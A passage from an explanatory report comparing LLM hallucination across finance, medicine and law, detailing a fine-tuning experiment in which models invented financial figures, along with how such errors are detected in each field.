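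Most of the errors the program flagged in the original model's output were false alarms. For example, the model had correctly copied an amount from an annual report, or repeated the source's remark that margins "remained stable". The program also missed real hallucinations. Two people checked a sample covering 50 texts, and of the hallucinations they agreed on, the program had missed only 1% of the overt ones but 47% and 46% at the other two levels. The fine-tuned models' true hallucination rates at those two levels are therefore probably higher than the table shows.

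In one test, the original model repeated the source's figure of a 142% rise in Nvidia's data centre revenue. The model trained on 1,000 examples of financial writing instead gave revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13% and operating cash flow of USD 1038 million, none of which appeared in the source. An analyst who follows Nvidia would notice the errors at once, but the same figures could look reasonable for a less familiar company.

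These figures came from a few phrases the model had memorised. The words "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of its summaries, whatever the source was about. Li and Liu call this template injection. It resembles the invented dose changes in the Boston discharge summaries, but Li and Liu did not trace the phrases to particular training examples or test a cleaned dataset, so the cause may differ.

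The second version was trained on more data and on different data, so either change could explain its higher rate of overt hallucination. To separate the two, Li and Liu trained another model on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone. Its overt rate was 17.9 percentage points lower than with 1,000 examples of the same type. A mixed dataset of 3,500 examples produced a rate 26.2 points higher than the 3,500 writing examples did. Li and Liu conclude that the type of data, particularly the calculations, caused the increase.

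Li and Liu caution that the fall of 17.9 points partly reflects omitted content. On artificial texts, the model trained on 3,500 writing examples kept repeating one sentence until it reached the length limit, which left less room for invented amounts. They consider the 26.2-point difference unaffected, but it is also measured from this model's hallucination rate of 64.6%. If the repetition lowered the measured rate by 10 points, the true rate would be 74.6%, and the effect of the type of data would shrink to 16.2 points. The direct difference between the first and second versions, 8.3 points, avoids this problem but again combines the effects of the amount and type of data.

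Training on calculations did improve arithmetic. A separate model trained only on calculations came within 1% of the right answer on 16 of 50 problems, while the original model never did. But learning to calculate a figure evidently doesn't teach a model when to leave one out. Standard tests could also miss the damage. The model trained on 1,000 writing examples scored higher than the original at listing key points (4.9 out of 5, versus 3.8) but much lower at summarising (1.6, versus 4.7), though each score is based on only ten samples.

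Li and Liu suggest sending texts without amounts to the original model and using retrieval to supply missing figures, but they tested neither. They also used only one small model, and fine-tuning may cause less invention of amounts in larger ones. A bank that fine-tunes any model could easily repeat the most revealing part of the experiment by asking the model to summarize texts without amounts and counting the amounts in its summaries.

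### What transfers and what depends on the field

The causes of hallucination are more similar across fields than the error rates are. In both medicine and finance, fine-tuning taught models to add details that were not in the source. In both medicine and law, retrieval reduced hallucination, but errors in search and reasoning remained. How much a remedy helps depends on whether someone can look up the correct answer, which varies within each field. A program can check whether a case exists or whether an amount appears in an annual report, but it takes judgment to decide whether a case supports an argument or a drug suits a patient. Forecasts of next year's profits, like sepsis scores, are hard to check in advance because the outcome is not yet known.

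Sources also go out of date at different speeds. A single ruling can make years of accurate legal writing wrong, while the German cancer guideline was still in use as a test standard five years after publication. The right answer in law also depends on the place and the court, and *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluators should test for both. Company figures go out of date every quarter, but this hardly affects a summary of one report, because the report fixes the date. A legal research tool therefore needs constant updating, while a tool that summarises a financial report mainly needs to stay faithful to it.

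The fields differ most in who does the checking. A lawyer's opponent has a strong incentive to find mistakes, and the lender's lawyer found the first invented cases in the New York foreclosure appeal. Lawyers also scrutinize judges' work, and two US federal judges withdrew AI-assisted opinions after lawyers pointed out hallucinated citations, according to TechNewsWorld's *Law Firms Grapple With Hallucinated Legal Logic, Shadow AI*. Nobody has a comparable incentive to look for mistakes in a discharge summary or a bank's internal report, so an error there may go unnoticed until someone acts on it. The 2,334 court cases are poor evidence that AI is less reliable in law than in medicine, because courts are unusually good at exposing this kind of error and publish what they find.
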